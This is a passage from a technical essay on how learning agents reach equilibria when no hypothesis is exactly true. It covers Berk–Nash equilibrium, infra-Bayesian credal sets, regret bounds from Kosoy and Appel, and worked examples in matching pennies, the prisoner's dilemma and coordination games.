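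Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium if the hypotheses satisfy a richness condition. Roughly, a hypothesis may assign probability zero to a possible event only if there are hypotheses arbitrarily close to it that give the event positive probability. Without the condition there may be no equilibrium. Suppose option A succeeds a quarter of the time and option B three quarters of the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time. Under the second, both succeed a quarter of the time. The payoffs make A the best choice under the first hypothesis and B the best choice under the second. If the agent keeps choosing B, the first hypothesis fits the evidence perfectly, so the agent should choose A. But once A succeeds, the first hypothesis is ruled out and the agent should choose B.

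If the class contains the truth and the evidence identifies it for every action, Berk–Nash equilibria are exactly Nash equilibria. A model can meet these conditions even if it seems to misdescribe how the world works. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a government believes that any inflation lowers unemployment, when only surprise inflation does. For any fixed public expectations, some version of the government's model fits the data exactly, and the government chooses the same policy as one that understands the economy.

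Berk–Nash equilibrium also has a basis in learning. When players with slightly perturbed payoffs play repeatedly, update by Bayes' rule and maximise their payoff in the current round, their behaviour can settle only on such an equilibrium. It may not settle, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees convergence for players with a grain of truth.

These players also believe that their environment is stationary, so they don't consider opponents who react to their past actions. For example, a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma might consider only opponents who cooperate with some fixed probability each round. Defection is always better against such opponents, so the player defects. If the opponent is actually playing tit for tat, the opponent defects from round 2 on. The player concludes that the opponent never cooperates, and this belief correctly predicts the rest of the game. The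 player earns 1/4 a round, while cooperating would have earned 3/4.

### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for the non-realizable case. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lists the grain of truth among the problems infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve. The main change from Bayesian learning is that a hypothesis may leave part of the opponent's behaviour unspecified.

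*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the Ellsberg paradox to motivate *credal sets*, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the red and black bets would have to add up to $100 for each urn. A credal set can explain it if the agent values each option by its worst case over the set and chooses the option with the highest value. For example, if the probability of red in the second urn ranges from 40% to 60%, the agent values a bet on either colour at $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

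In the version for learning, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. It is true if, in every round and after every history, the actual distribution of outcomes lies in the set for the action taken. The distribution may vary within that set in any way, so the environment can change over time, react to the player's past moves, or be hostile. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights daily. The total number of trips residents make to the beach and the cinema is predictable on average, but the split between them is not. A hypothesis can specify the average total without constraining the split.

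Several hypotheses can be true at once, since any environment that satisfies a narrow hypothesis also satisfies every broader one that contains it. The hypothesis that allows everything is true of every opponent, including those that no program can simulate. A player whose class includes this hypothesis therefore never rules out the true opponent, but the hypothesis guarantees very little.

*Regret* measures how well such a player learns. Let V, the value of a hypothesis, be the highest expected reward per round that a player who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. The regret after N rounds is N × V minus the player's expected total reward in the worst environment that satisfies the hypothesis. If the regret is small for every hypothesis in the class, the player's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value among the true hypotheses, even if the player doesn't know which ones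 are true.

### Matching pennies with a partly known opponent

Suppose the player gets 1 for matching the opponent and 0 otherwise. If the player plays heads with probability x, an unconstrained opponent can hold the expected payoff to the smaller of x and 1 − x. The player can therefore guarantee at most 1/2, by tossing a fair coin. Kosoy assumes that nature sees the player's choice before responding, so the choice here has to be the probability x, not the side that comes up.

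Suppose now that the opponent plays heads with probability at least 70% in every round, regardless of past play. If the player plays heads with probability x ≥ 1/2, his expected payoff is at least 0.3 + 0.4x per round, so always playing heads guarantees 0.7. The player doesn't need to know anything else about how the opponent chooses moves. If the opponent plays heads 95% of the time, always playing heads yields 0.95.

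The player may not know which side the opponent favours, which leaves two hypotheses, "heads at least 70%" and "tails at least 70%". A simple rule is to play whichever side the opponent has played more often so far and toss a coin at ties. If the opponent favours heads, the probability that heads is not ahead after n rounds is at most e^(−0.08n), by a standard bound on sums of random variables. Summing over all n, the expected number of rounds in which the player chooses the wrong side or tosses a coin is at most about 13. Each such round adds at most 0.7 to the regret, so the regret stays below 10 however long the game lasts.

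This rule is safe only if one of the two hypotheses is true. An opponent who always plays the side that has been less frequent can limit it to winning a quarter of the rounds, worse than tossing a coin. No-regret learning needs no prior and compares the player only with the best fixed move in hindsight. It secures a win rate of 1/2 against every opponent and 0.7 against a biased one, with an expected shortfall of at most about 59 wins in 10,000 rounds.

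### Finite-time bounds

Sets of distributions are more useful when the player has many actions, or when the constraint on the environment depends on the action, as with the traffic lights. Kosoy's algorithm for such problems keeps a list of the hypotheses that the evidence has not yet excluded. It picks the one with the highest value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the outcomes rule out a substantial part of the list. Even if the chosen hypothesis is false, the player still receives the value it predicts as long as the outcomes look as though it were true, and outcomes that fall short of that value are evidence against it.

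The proof covers hypotheses that impose linear conditions on the outcome probabilities, where the family of possible conditions is finite-dimensional. Regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The constant factor grows with the square of the family's dimension and with two other parameters, one for the scale of the conditions and one for the angle at which they intersect the set of possible outcomes. Kosoy proves that any bound of this kind must depend on both parameters.

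Kosoy shows that regret grows only like ln N in repeated zero-sum games with an unknown payoff matrix, provided there is a fixed gap between the matrices that call for different play. But the bound contains the factor K^(17/3) divided by the gap, where K is the number of move combinations. For a game with two moves per player, K^(17/3) is about 2,600. With a gap of 0.1 and constants ignored, the bound falls below the ordinary √N bound only after more than 10¹¹ rounds.

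Constraints in the form of inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs problems whose hypotheses are close to lower bounds on a certain quantity. In D dimensions, any algorithm's regret can grow as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), which is N^0.9 for D = 21. The "at least 70%" hypotheses are also inequalities, but they are easy to learn only because there are two of them and the opponent's moves are visible.

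Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to arbitrary classes of set-valued hypotheses. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they determine for which classes regret can grow as a power of N with exponent below 1. The method resembles logical induction in that its forecasting component imitates a prediction market.

### Constraints that span several rounds

The extension covers tasks in which each action affects what happens next. The player goes through T episodes of H steps each. At each step, the current state and the action determine a set of possible distributions for the next state, and an adversary picks one of these distributions.

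This can express partial knowledge of a strategy. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma knows only that the opponent copies the player's previous move with probability at least 80%. Always cooperating then guarantees an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 in every round after the first, while always defecting guarantees only 1/4. The player who believed in a fixed probability of cooperation could not discover this, because that player considered only opponents who do not react.

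Appel and Kosoy bound the regret by H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. For large T this improves on an earlier bound that grew like T^(2/3). A player now needs 100 times as many episodes, instead of 1,000 times as many, to cut the average loss per episode to a tenth. The result depends on their definition of regret, because regret against the best policy in hindsight, the more common standard, must grow exponentially with the length of an episode in some tasks of this kind.

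### Running time

Everything in these theories is computable, at least for finite games, and some of it takes little computation. A Bayesian with finitely many wrong hypotheses only has to update one weight for each. In a single-round game, a player who knows the constraint on the opponent can find the best guarantee by linear programming if the constraint is linear.

Kosoy did not analyse the running time of the 2024 algorithm for learning the constraint, and Appel and Kosoy state that theirs is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √T in tasks with several steps. They mention an earlier polynomial-time algorithm that does so for zero-sum games if the player can observe the opponent's actions. They consider that assumption unnatural for an agent facing nature, but players in a repeated game usually see each other's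 moves.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent, limited to problems without states and with finitely many outcomes. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment that it could not describe with a single probability distribution. It also chose the better option in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. That environment depends on the agent's policy, as does the behavior of an opponent who reads the agent's program. But a problem without states is much simpler than a repeated game against a learner.

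### No mutual prediction

A hypothesis may be as narrow as a single strategy, but no computable player can have low regret for every hypothesis in a class that includes each computable opponent as its own hypothesis, with the unconstrained hypothesis added as a safeguard. In matching pennies, the value of a hypothesis containing only one deterministic strategy is 1, because a player who knows the next move always wins. But every computable player has an evader, like the one described earlier, against which it wins only about half the rounds. Its regret for the hypothesis containing only that evader therefore grows by about 1/2 per round.

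A player with the unconstrained hypothesis does better than an ordinary Bayesian against an opponent that neither can learn to predict. The Bayesian with hypotheses of 40% and 60% lost every round to such an opponent, whereas a player with the unconstrained hypothesis can still secure 1/2. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict each other, but two learners of equal power cannot do so in general.

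In zero-sum games, players' average payoffs can converge to those of the equilibrium even if they don't predict each other accurately. Suppose both players in matching pennies have a regret of at most r after N rounds for the unconstrained hypothesis. Each player's expected number of wins is then at least N/2 − r and, since the wins add up to N, at most N/2 + r. If r grows more slowly than N, the average payoffs converge to those of the equilibrium. This requires no shared oracle, no common prior and no hypothesis about how the other player thinks.

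### The price in games of shared interest

In the left-or-right coordination game described earlier, suppose each player gets 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Each player's payoffs are then the same as those of the matching player in matching pennies. The worst-case rule uses only the player's own payoffs, so it treats a partner and an enemy the same. With an unconstrained partner, it recommends a coin toss, which guarantees 1/2. Two players who both follow the rule keep matching in only half the rounds, although they could match in all of them. Neither has any regret by the definition above, since each receives the full value of the hypothesis.

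Hypotheses that make stronger predictions can help. Suppose both players follow the earlier rule for the two 70% hypotheses, playing whichever side the other has chosen more often and tossing a coin at ties. If they match in the first round, they stay on that side. If they don't, each switches to the other's side, so they miss again and the record is tied. They then toss coins again. On average, they lose two rounds before they match for good.

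The regret bounds do not imply this success, because they apply only if the partner satisfies one of the hypotheses from the start, and a partner who is still adapting satisfies neither. In matching pennies, an opponent could hold the same rule to winning a quarter of the rounds, so a player who uses it gives up some safety for a chance to coordinate. Players who share a reflective oracle predict each other correctly, but they may still fail to coordinate because both may toss coins.

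Diffractor and Vanessa described the applications to multi-agent theory as more speculative than the rest of infra-Bayesianism. The later bounds concern one learner and an adversary, which covers zero-sum games but not two learners with shared interests. Like the folk theorem for bounded rational inductive agents, they guarantee each player a minimum payoff but do not determine how much more two such players will get when they play each other.
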